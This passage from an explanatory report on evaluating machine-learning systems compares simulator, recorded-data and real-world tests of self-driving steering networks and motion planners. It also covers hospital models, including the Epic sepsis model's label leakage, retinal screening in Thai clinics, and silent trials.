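
### From the simulator to a small physical car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a Donkey Car, a self-driving model one-sixteenth the size of a real car. It drove at up to 5 km/h on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They built a simulated copy of the track from a photograph and matched the simulated camera to the real one.

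The team tested three steering networks, including Chauffeur. They trained one version of each on 30 laps of manual driving in the simulator and another on 30 laps with the physical car. All six versions then completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

On these laps, the steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the simulator and on the real track, but the car's position on the track differed for all three networks. The physical car took sharper turns and corrected its course more often. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the car's movement may be the causes. They point out that measuring only the steering angles, as a recorded-input test does, would have led them to conclude wrongly that the simulator reproduced the driving well.

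The team altered the camera images during the drive to make the networks fail. It used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and lower contrast, at five strengths each. It also added adversarial patterns, which are small changes designed to push the steering to one side. The networks drove 642 laps, which formed 321 pairs of one simulated and one physical lap under the same conditions.

The severity of the outcome matched in 185 pairs, or 58 per cent. With corrupted images, the physical car did worse in 76 of 285 pairs and the simulated one in 44, so the simulator underestimated the harm more often than it overestimated it. With adversarial patterns, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 pairs and the physical car in none. Chauffeur failed eight of its twelve adversarial laps in the simulator and none on the real track. A developer relying on the simulator would have worried about attacks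 that did not work on the physical car and missed some of the harm done by blur.

Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict which successes in the simulator would turn into failures on the track. They ran each network several times on each image, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of its answers to measure uncertainty. The networks completed the simulated lap in 86 conditions, and 25 of these led to a failure with the physical car. Testing the physical car in only the 42 conditions with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

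The other four were all serious failures, with the car leaving the track for good. The paper's figure of 5 per cent for missed failures is their share of all 86 conditions; they make up 19 per cent of the 21 serious failures. Uncertainty is therefore useful for deciding which physical tests to run first, but skipping the rest would be risky.

Because each environment had its own version of every network, some of the mismatches may come from differences in training. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoids this problem by using the same software in every environment. It tests two systems on a small car that has to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. One is a steering network trained on real camera images. The other finds obstacles with a LiDAR-like depth sensor and plans a path around them.

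The study also included two forms of hardware-in-the-loop testing, which fall between closed-loop simulation and fully real driving. In the first, the real car drove around the room, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added. Cameras around the track measured the car's position to within a millimetre, which kept the simulated and real scenes aligned. The table shows the number of failed runs in the three cases where the results differed.

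| System and course | Closed-loop simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR system, same course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The closed-loop simulation was wrong in all three cases. All five simulated failures occurred in the one case where the real car never failed, and none occurred in the two cases where it did. The totals were still fairly close, with five failures in 16 runs in simulation and seven with the real car. On an easier course with obstacles in plain view, neither the simulated car nor the real one failed in any of the four set-ups.

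The simulated car turned more tightly than the real one. Its average turning radius was 0.98 metres to either side, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. This difference was not the main cause of the wrong answers. With simulated camera images, the network left the lane in all five runs even when it drove the real car, whose turning was not simulated. The LiDAR system completed all eight real runs when the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles, so its four failures had come from its sensing.

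Each comparison used a small number of runs. If the simulated and real failure rates were equal, chance would still put all the failures on the side where they occurred, simulated or real, about one time in 252 for the camera network at the bend, one in 26 for the LiDAR system and one in 20 for the unfamiliar room. The first result is secure, but the other two need more runs. Both projects also used slow model cars in rooms without traffic, so their percentages will not carry over to full-size cars. The projects do show that a closed-loop simulation can reveal accumulated errors and still mispredict which drives will fail, especially if its images differ from those of the real camera.

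### Networks that only warn the driver

Ul Haq and colleagues expect closed-loop testing to lose its advantage when a network warns the driver but doesn't steer. Such a network's predictions do not control the car, so its errors cannot accumulate. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore consider a recorded-input test sufficient, but they did not test this because every network in their study steered the car.

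The argument holds up to the first warning, just as it holds up to the first braking request in a replay of recorded drives. After the warning, the driver may steer back into the lane, and the recording no longer matches what would happen on the road. Developers can avoid this problem by counting only the first warning in each encounter.

A larger problem is that drivers may change their habits once they have the system. Suppose a group of drivers leaves the lane by mistake 1,000 times a year, and the network detects 98 per cent of these cases and misses 20. If the drivers rely on the warnings and pay less attention, they might leave the lane 2,000 times. The network would then miss 40 cases, although its score on recordings would still be 98 per cent. False alarms can also lead drivers to ignore warnings. If they ignore half of all warnings, 490 of the 980 correct ones achieve nothing.

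Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, found a comparable effect with simulated household robots that decide for themselves when to help. Some methods had looked strong in the usual tests, which kept human behaviour fixed. Their performance collapsed when the simulated user adapted to the robot, and some caused more work than they saved. The comparison with driver warnings is loose, because a household robot moves objects itself and a language model played the user. But the result shows how a test can overstate a system's benefit if the person in it never reacts.

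Recordings can show how reliably a warning system gives its first warning at the right moment on drives like the recorded ones. To claim that the warnings keep cars in their lanes, a manufacturer has to test them with drivers who can respond, and for long enough for the drivers' habits to change.

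## Driving planners scored against recorded human drivers

A planner decides where the car goes, rather than leaving the steering to a person as a warning network does. It uses data on the road, the traffic and the car's speed to produce a path for the next few seconds. Developers can run it on recordings of human drivers and compare its path with the one the human took.

### The distance from the human's path

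A planner typically gives its path as a series of points, for example one every half-second for three seconds. The usual score is the average distance between these points and the human's positions at the same times:

average displacement error = (1/N) × Σ distance between planned point k and the human's point k

Many papers call this the L2 error. Lower is better, and computing it takes nothing but the recording.

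Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a van parked 20 metres ahead, and the human driver steers around it at the same speed with half a metre of clearance. One planner copies this path but passes 60 centimetres closer and hits the van, so its error is at most 0.6 metres. Another planner brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops safely behind the van. After three seconds, the human is 17.5 metres further on, and the second planner's average error over that time is about 7.5 metres, so the score ranks the collision far above the safe stop.

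A recording shows only one of the several acceptable paths that most roads allow. The score also favours networks trained to imitate human drivers, because it measures almost exactly what their training minimised. As with the steering networks, errors never build up when a planner is tested on a recording.

### Planning without a view of the road

In 2023, two groups tested how well a planner could score without perceiving its surroundings. Both used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore, which most researchers at the time used to compare their planners.

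In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no camera or LiDAR data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two leading planners that used cameras. Its planned paths hit something in 0.19 per cent of cases and VAD's in 0.14 per cent, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

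The collision count was too coarse to confirm such a small difference. It used a grid of 50-centimetre squares, on which about 2 per cent of the human drivers' paths overlapped an obstacle, although none of the drivers had hit anything. The command given to the planner also revealed part of the human driver's path, because it was "turn left" whenever the driver moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. Adding the command reduced the network's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

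In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions too, because a human driver had produced them. They used a finer 10-centimetre grid and added a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The table gives averages over one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Distance from human's path | Paths hitting a road user or obstacle | Paths crossing the road edge |
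|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Same VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Small network, own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

When Li and colleagues gave the planner VAD blank images, it detected no objects, yet its path error rose by only nine centimetres. When they kept the original images but halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD had learned to extend the car's current motion, which works well on a dataset where 73.9 per cent of the driving is straight ahead.

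The road-edge measure separates the planners better, but a planner can score well on it by barely moving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its paths crossed the road edge in 1.23 per cent of cases, fewer than any planner in the table. Improving one measure can also worsen another. UniAD's optional last step, which bends its path away from obstacles, reduced collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent.

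Zhai and colleagues' network used no perception data, yet it got a better distance score than planners that did. They call it an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

Neither group had a closed-loop test to compare with. The nuPlan benchmark provides one, with 1,300 hours of recorded driving and a simulator in which a planner drives for 15 seconds from a recorded starting point. Planners receive the true positions of all road users, so the simulator tests their decisions but not perception.

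Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran planners on 1,118 scenarios in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop score, from 0 to 100, reflects errors in position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In the closed-loop test, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the tested car, depending on the version.

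| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, then learned) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for following the car in front, was more than twenty years old at the time. It ranked last when scored against recordings but beat every learned planner in closed loop. For the first six planners in the table, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reacting traffic is about −0.8. Six planners are too few for a precise figure, but the two rankings are nearly reversed.

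In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human but stayed safely on the road, so it scored badly against the recording and well in closed loop. PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, predicted the human's lane correctly but then drifted off the road as its errors accumulated. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 77 to 54.

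PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence against the distance score. It takes its path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to move the points after the first two seconds closer to where a human would probably be. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but did not change the driving, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the three scores.

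*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, found the same reversal but cautioned that the reacting traffic also follows a version of IDM, which may favour an IDM planner. This can't explain much of the result, because IDM scored 76 against replayed traffic, where it had no such advantage.

### Rolling a plan out against recorded traffic

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark by several of the same researchers, scores what would happen if the car followed the plan. The planner receives real camera and LiDAR data from one moment and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows that path on a map seen from above, at ten steps per second, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The simulation needs no new camera images because the planner receives no further input.

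The score for each scene is:

score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) ÷ 12

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. P is the car's progress, from 0 to 1, relative to what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. T is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time away from a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is smooth. In the parked van example, the planner that copied the human and hit the van scores 0. The planner that stopped might have a progress of 0.4, which gives it a score of (2 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.75, so it now correctly ranks above the planner that hit the van.

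NAVSIM also removes the easy scenes. On the unfiltered data, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79 out of 100, against 91 for human drivers. NAVSIM dropped every scene in which this simple car scored above 80 and every scene in which the human scored below 80. On the remaining scenes, the simple car scored 22 and the humans 95. NAVSIM also takes the turning command from the lane map instead of the human's future path. On the resulting test set, a network without cameras or LiDAR scored 66, while the best planners that had them scored 84, so sensor data now made a clear difference.

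The developers ran 151 planners through both NAVSIM's scoring and nuPlan's closed-loop simulator to see whether the score predicts closed-loop driving. NAVSIM's score correlated better with the closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did for each of the five types of planner. A later test of 83 planners, described below, found a correlation of 0.83 for a similar single rollout, but one in which the other vehicles reacted.

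NAVSIM assumes that other road users don't respond to the tested car for four seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres. This can produce the same false collisions as extended replays of test drives, because the replayed cars never brake for the tested one. NAVSIM can also miss real faults. It doesn't penalise the tested car when another vehicle runs into it from behind, so a planner can brake for no reason in heavy traffic and lose only a little progress. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommends also testing in a simulator such as CARLA.

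### Generated views from nearby positions

A single four-second plan cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds a second plan that starts where the recorded car never was. The camera images for this plan are generated with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to the recorded photographs and computes what a camera in another position would see.

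They generate these images before testing any planner. Around the point that the human reached after four seconds, they place views every half-metre to each side, up to two metres, and every five metres along the road. The planner first makes a plan from the real recording, which gets a score s₁. It then makes a new four-second plan from each generated view. The views nearest to where the first plan ended count most:

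weight of a view = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1

Here d is the distance between the view and the end of the first plan. The final score is s₁ multiplied by the weighted average of the later scores.

With d in metres, a view exactly where the first plan ended has a weight of 1, a view half a metre away 0.29, and a view one metre away less than 0.01. A planner that drifts to the left is judged mainly on how it drives from there. Suppose the planner scores 0.5 from the exact position and 0.9 from half a metre away. The weighted average is (0.5 + 0.29 × 0.9) ÷ 1.29 = 0.59, and with s₁ = 0.9 the final score is 0.53.

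Cao and colleagues compared this score with scores from eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for scoring a single plan. A straight-line fit would account for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, against about 70% for the single-plan score. The method needed an average of 13 plans per scene instead of 80.

The 0.89 figure comes from planners that received true positions, so it does not test the generated images. Cao and colleagues checked those separately with a camera-based planner called LTF. It scored 61.0 on images generated from the original positions, almost the same as its 62.3 on the real ones, although it recognised roads and vehicles less accurately in the generated images. It scored 44.2 on images generated from the displaced positions, where no real photographs exist for comparison.

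The 83 planners also ranged from ones that hold a constant speed to PDM-Closed, and such large differences are easy to detect. If the planners' scores were only a third as spread out, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would fall from 0.89 to about 0.55. The score is therefore a much weaker guide for choosing between planners that are about equally good, which is the choice developers usually want to make.

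Finally, the surrounding vehicles followed IDM in the new test as well as in nuPlan's reactive simulation. A shared mistake about how people drive would not lower the correlation. IDM sets each vehicle's acceleration by the formula

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the gap that the rule aims for. The exponent δ controls how gently the vehicle approaches its target speed. If a planner cuts in and leaves half the desired gap, (s*/s)² is 4. A vehicle already at its target speed then brakes at 4a, or 4 metres per second squared if a is 1. It does so immediately, because the formula contains no reaction time and no distracted drivers.

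Dauner and colleagues had already described replayed traffic as too aggressive and IDM traffic as unrealistically passive. A planner that forces its way into gaps may therefore look dangerous in NAVSIM, which replays traffic, and safe in pseudo-simulation, which uses IDM traffic. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements in both, so one who stepped out because the human driver had slowed down for her will also step out in front of a planner that doesn't. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts driving on real roads.

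### The benchmarks in 2026

NAVSIM's second version adopted pseudo-simulation as its scoring method. Its hardest test set, navhard, has 450 real starting points and 5,462 generated ones. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led the public ranking with 56.6 points out of 100, but it is given true positions rather than having to estimate them. DrivoR was the best of the other planners, with 54.5, and a car driven at constant velocity scored 11.4. DrivoR still had trouble staying in its lane when it started off the human driver's path, scoring 94.8 for lane keeping on the real starting points and 56.0 on the generated ones.

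Results under the name "NAVSIM v2" are not all comparable. Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from calling a result NAVSIM v2 if it applies the new score to the older test set, navtest, without the generated views. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (October 2026) reported both navtest and navhard as NAVSIM v2 benchmarks. It also tested its planners in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that generates new images at every step and includes surrounding vehicles that react.

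Recent papers treat scores on recordings as preliminary evidence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls them auxiliary indicators. *BLUE* (2026) uses NAVSIM for its real images alongside three closed-loop benchmarks in CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (May 2026) still found no systematic study of how well NAVSIM's measures predict closed-loop performance, and compared those measures with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The earlier correlations came from nuPlan, where planners do not use cameras.

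Generated images remain a weak point for closed-loop simulators too. Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowSim* that a simulator that reconstructs a scene from one drive has to extrapolate once the car leaves the recorded path. Their method skips the images and predicts the planner's internal representation of the scene, taking 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. To check the predictions, they compare the planner's outputs from them with its outputs from real images of the same moment. Such images exist only along the recorded path, so the check can't establish how accurate the method is away from it.

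### Reweighting recorded outcomes

Off-policy evaluation does not need to simulate other road users, because it uses each recording unchanged, including how they responded. It gives a recording more weight if the new model would have been more likely than the recorded driver to act that way, and less weight if it would have been less likely.

Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters the driver braked 20 times and drove on 80 times. Braking ended well in 18 of the 20 cases and driving on in 60 of the 80, so 78 per cent ended well overall. A new model would brake with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. To estimate how often its encounters would end well without having it drive, we give each recording with braking a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 and each of the others a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The estimate is (18 × 2 + 60 × 0.75) ÷ 100, or 81 per cent.

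For a drive with many decisions, the ratios multiply:

weight = Π (new model's probability of the recorded action at step t ÷ recorded driver's probability of it)

If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At ten decisions a second, 20 steps take two seconds of driving. If 10,000 recordings included one with this weight and the rest had a weight of 1, that recording would make up 99 per cent of the total weight, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the outcome of that one drive.

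The test set would usually contain no recording that matches the new model at every step. Suppose the recorded driver chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new model always chooses the same one. Only about one recording in a million matches the model throughout. A set of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a match, and without one every recording's weight is zero. Developers can cap the weights so that no recording dominates, but this biases the estimate because the capped weights no longer fully correct for the difference between the model and the recorded driver.

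Nobody knows the probability that a human driver would brake at a given moment, so developers must estimate it. Errors in these estimates compound. If each ratio is 10 per cent too high, the weight after 20 steps is 6.7 times its correct value. Recordings of older driving software may be no better, because a program that always responds the same way to a given situation provides no evidence about any other action.

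Off-policy evaluation assumes that other road users would respond to the new model as they did to the recorded driver when both take the same action. The assumption can fail if the response depended on something the sensors missed. For example, a driver may have slowed down after a pedestrian caught his eye, and she may have crossed because he nodded. Software that slows down in the same way cannot nod, so she might stay on the kerb.

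The method works better for single decisions, such as whether to sound a warning, because the weight is then one ratio instead of a product of twenty. A few thousand recordings can be enough if the recorded system sometimes chose each option.

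## Hospital prediction models on past patient records

Many hospital models only estimate a patient's risk of a complication from their electronic record and alert a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. Like a network that warns a driver, such a model doesn't control what happens next, so testing it on recorded inputs should work well. But patient records include tests and drugs that staff ordered because they already suspected the illness, and a model can get a high score by detecting those orders.

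Epic Systems, a maker of software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

### The developer's figure and the hospital's

Developers usually evaluate a sepsis prediction model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

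Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model in an information sheet, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67 per cent).

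It therefore found 843 cases, about one for every eight stays with an alert. In most of these, the patient had received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 patients, one for every 38 stays with an alert, are those an alert could have helped most.

The AUC of 0.63 measures how well the model ranks patients. TechTarget misread it as meaning that the model identifies patients at risk 63 per cent of the time. The model found 33 per cent of sepsis cases, a share called its recall (or sensitivity, in medicine).

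The two AUC figures can differ without Epic having miscalculated. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. These codes record that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not when it began, so a test based on them can't separate early warnings from high scores that came after the illness was obvious.

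### Clinicians' suspicions in the record

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this timing matters. They evaluated the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, using three cut-off times. For each stay they used the highest score before the cut-off, because it determines whether an alert would have gone off by then.

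| Scores counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues took four kinds of order as signs that clinicians had begun to act: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who ordered them could raise the score.

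A small example shows how much such an order can contribute. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Before they meet the criteria, doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them, and also for 95 of the 950 other patients. A very simple model gives a score of 1 to every patient with an order and 0 to everyone else. If we pick one patient from each group at random, the sepsis patient has the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two scores are equal with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a tie counts as half:

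AUC = 0.72 + 0.26 ÷ 2 = 0.85

The model looks good, but it flags only patients the doctors had already singled out. If the test counts only scores from before the first order, every patient has a score of 0 and the AUC falls to 0.5. Researchers call this problem label leakage. The nuScenes driving tests had a similar fault, because the turning command given to the planner came from the path the human driver was about to take.

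Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model using only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so the lack of early data may account for more than half of the Epic model's drop.

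Using each patient's highest score may also have made the model look worse than it was. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and the test seems to have counted their scores until discharge, while it counted a sepsis patient's scores only until the first order. A patient with more scores tends to have a higher maximum, even if their risk is no greater. This could lower the AUC of even a useful model, but it does not affect recall, and the model flagged only one in five sepsis patients before clinicians had begun to act.

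Epic disputed the wider conclusion. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Performance does vary, with published AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

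The formal criteria for sepsis are a late reference point for judging predictions. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use as ground truth. A model that warns two hours before the patient meets that definition counts as early in the test, but most of these clinicians would probably have started treatment already.

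Both Michigan studies used records of past hospital stays, so recorded data were enough to expose the problem. The records came from a hospital that supplied none of the model's training data, and Kamran and colleagues used a stricter cut-off. A developer with the same records could have applied that cut-off before release.

### The current version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version.

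In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after each had switched on the new version of the model. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model found 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians acted | Threshold | Precision | Sepsis cases left out |
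|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The stricter cut-off lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version depends much less on what clinicians already suspect. It also did better than the first version, whose AUC on the same patients was 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own AUC figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the hospitals' range.

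The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. A score of 14 triggered an alert at Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 to find the same share of cases. Most alerts were also false. Even at the best site, about three in four patients with an alert did not develop sepsis.

The 60 per cent recall is less impressive in light of the table's last column. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour if the blood count has not come back, so the study left out patients who met the criteria during that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of Michigan's cases.

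The new version was also sending real alerts during the study, which could have inflated its score. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, it could be recorded as sepsis and the alert would count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was small, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing staff the results, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

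### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A test set can also be too clean. Google developed a deep-learning system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. According to the preprint, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), the system's rate of missed cases was 23 percentage points lower than the human graders', and its false-positive rate was about two points higher.

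All 25,326 images were gradable, meaning good enough for a specialist to judge. Nurses in a busy clinic can't always take such photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too low in quality, often because the room was not dark enough. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere. The clinics also had to upload each photograph, so a slow internet connection could delay the whole queue.

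Rejecting a poor photograph is sensible, since a guess could miss the disease, but it changes how many patients the screening helps. Suppose that 100 people with serious eye disease come to the clinics, and that the system detects 97 per cent of cases on gradable photographs but rejects one photograph in five. It finds about 78 of the 100, and another 20 need a second appointment. If half of those 20 attend, the screening finds about 88 people in all. The 97 per cent figure is still correct for gradable photographs, but testing on stored images could not have shown how many patients would be left without a result.

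A later paper, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported better results. It analysed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme, who received the system's recommendation during their visit. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. The clinics referred 31.5 per cent of patients to a specialist, including those with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight.

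The screening took place between December 2018 and March 2020, roughly the same period as the fieldwork by Beede and colleagues, so the better results don't show that the clinics had since solved their problems. Beede and colleagues mainly studied how the system affected nurses and patients, while the later paper mainly measured how often the system's grades were right. Retina specialists checked every image during the screening as a safety measure, so it is unclear how well the programme would work without them. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, regards the accuracy as well supported but says important questions remain about the expected benefits, such as whether patients are more likely to follow a referral they receive on the spot.

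### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, engineers freeze the model and its alert threshold, then feed it patient data from the hospital's records in real time. The system stores each prediction with the time and hides it from the clinicians, who treat their patients as usual. Once the outcomes are known, researchers compare them with the stored predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at a children's hospital, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicted how long each child would stay.

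Researchers usually clean past records before using them. They may fill in late results, convert files to one format and remove incomplete cases. On the ward, a blood count may take an hour to arrive, a field may be empty, or a new machine may report results in different units. A silent trial tests the model under these conditions, on current patients instead of those treated several years ago.

It can also reveal that the original test set contained the wrong patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models within hospital records, gives the example of researchers selecting past patients by facts that only become known later. Removing everyone who turned out to have a different infection, for instance, would make the test too easy, because nobody can remove those patients from a live ward in advance.

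A silent trial doesn't prevent label leakage, however, because clinicians' orders enter the live record just as they enter the stored one and can still raise the model's score. Researchers still have to count only the predictions made before the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did.

### A kidney model that failed its first silent trial

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 in a silent trial at the hospital from August to December 2020. In the trial, the model predicted surgery for all 523 kidney images, including those of healthy kidneys.

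The researchers first suspected that a change in the patients explained the model's poor performance. The children in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and the proportions of left and right kidneys had changed. But when they gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, the AUC rose only to 0.51.

The cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. JPEG decoding had mattered far less in the phone tests by Cidon and colleagues. A random split of the original data could not have revealed the kidney model's fault, because both parts contained only JPEGs.

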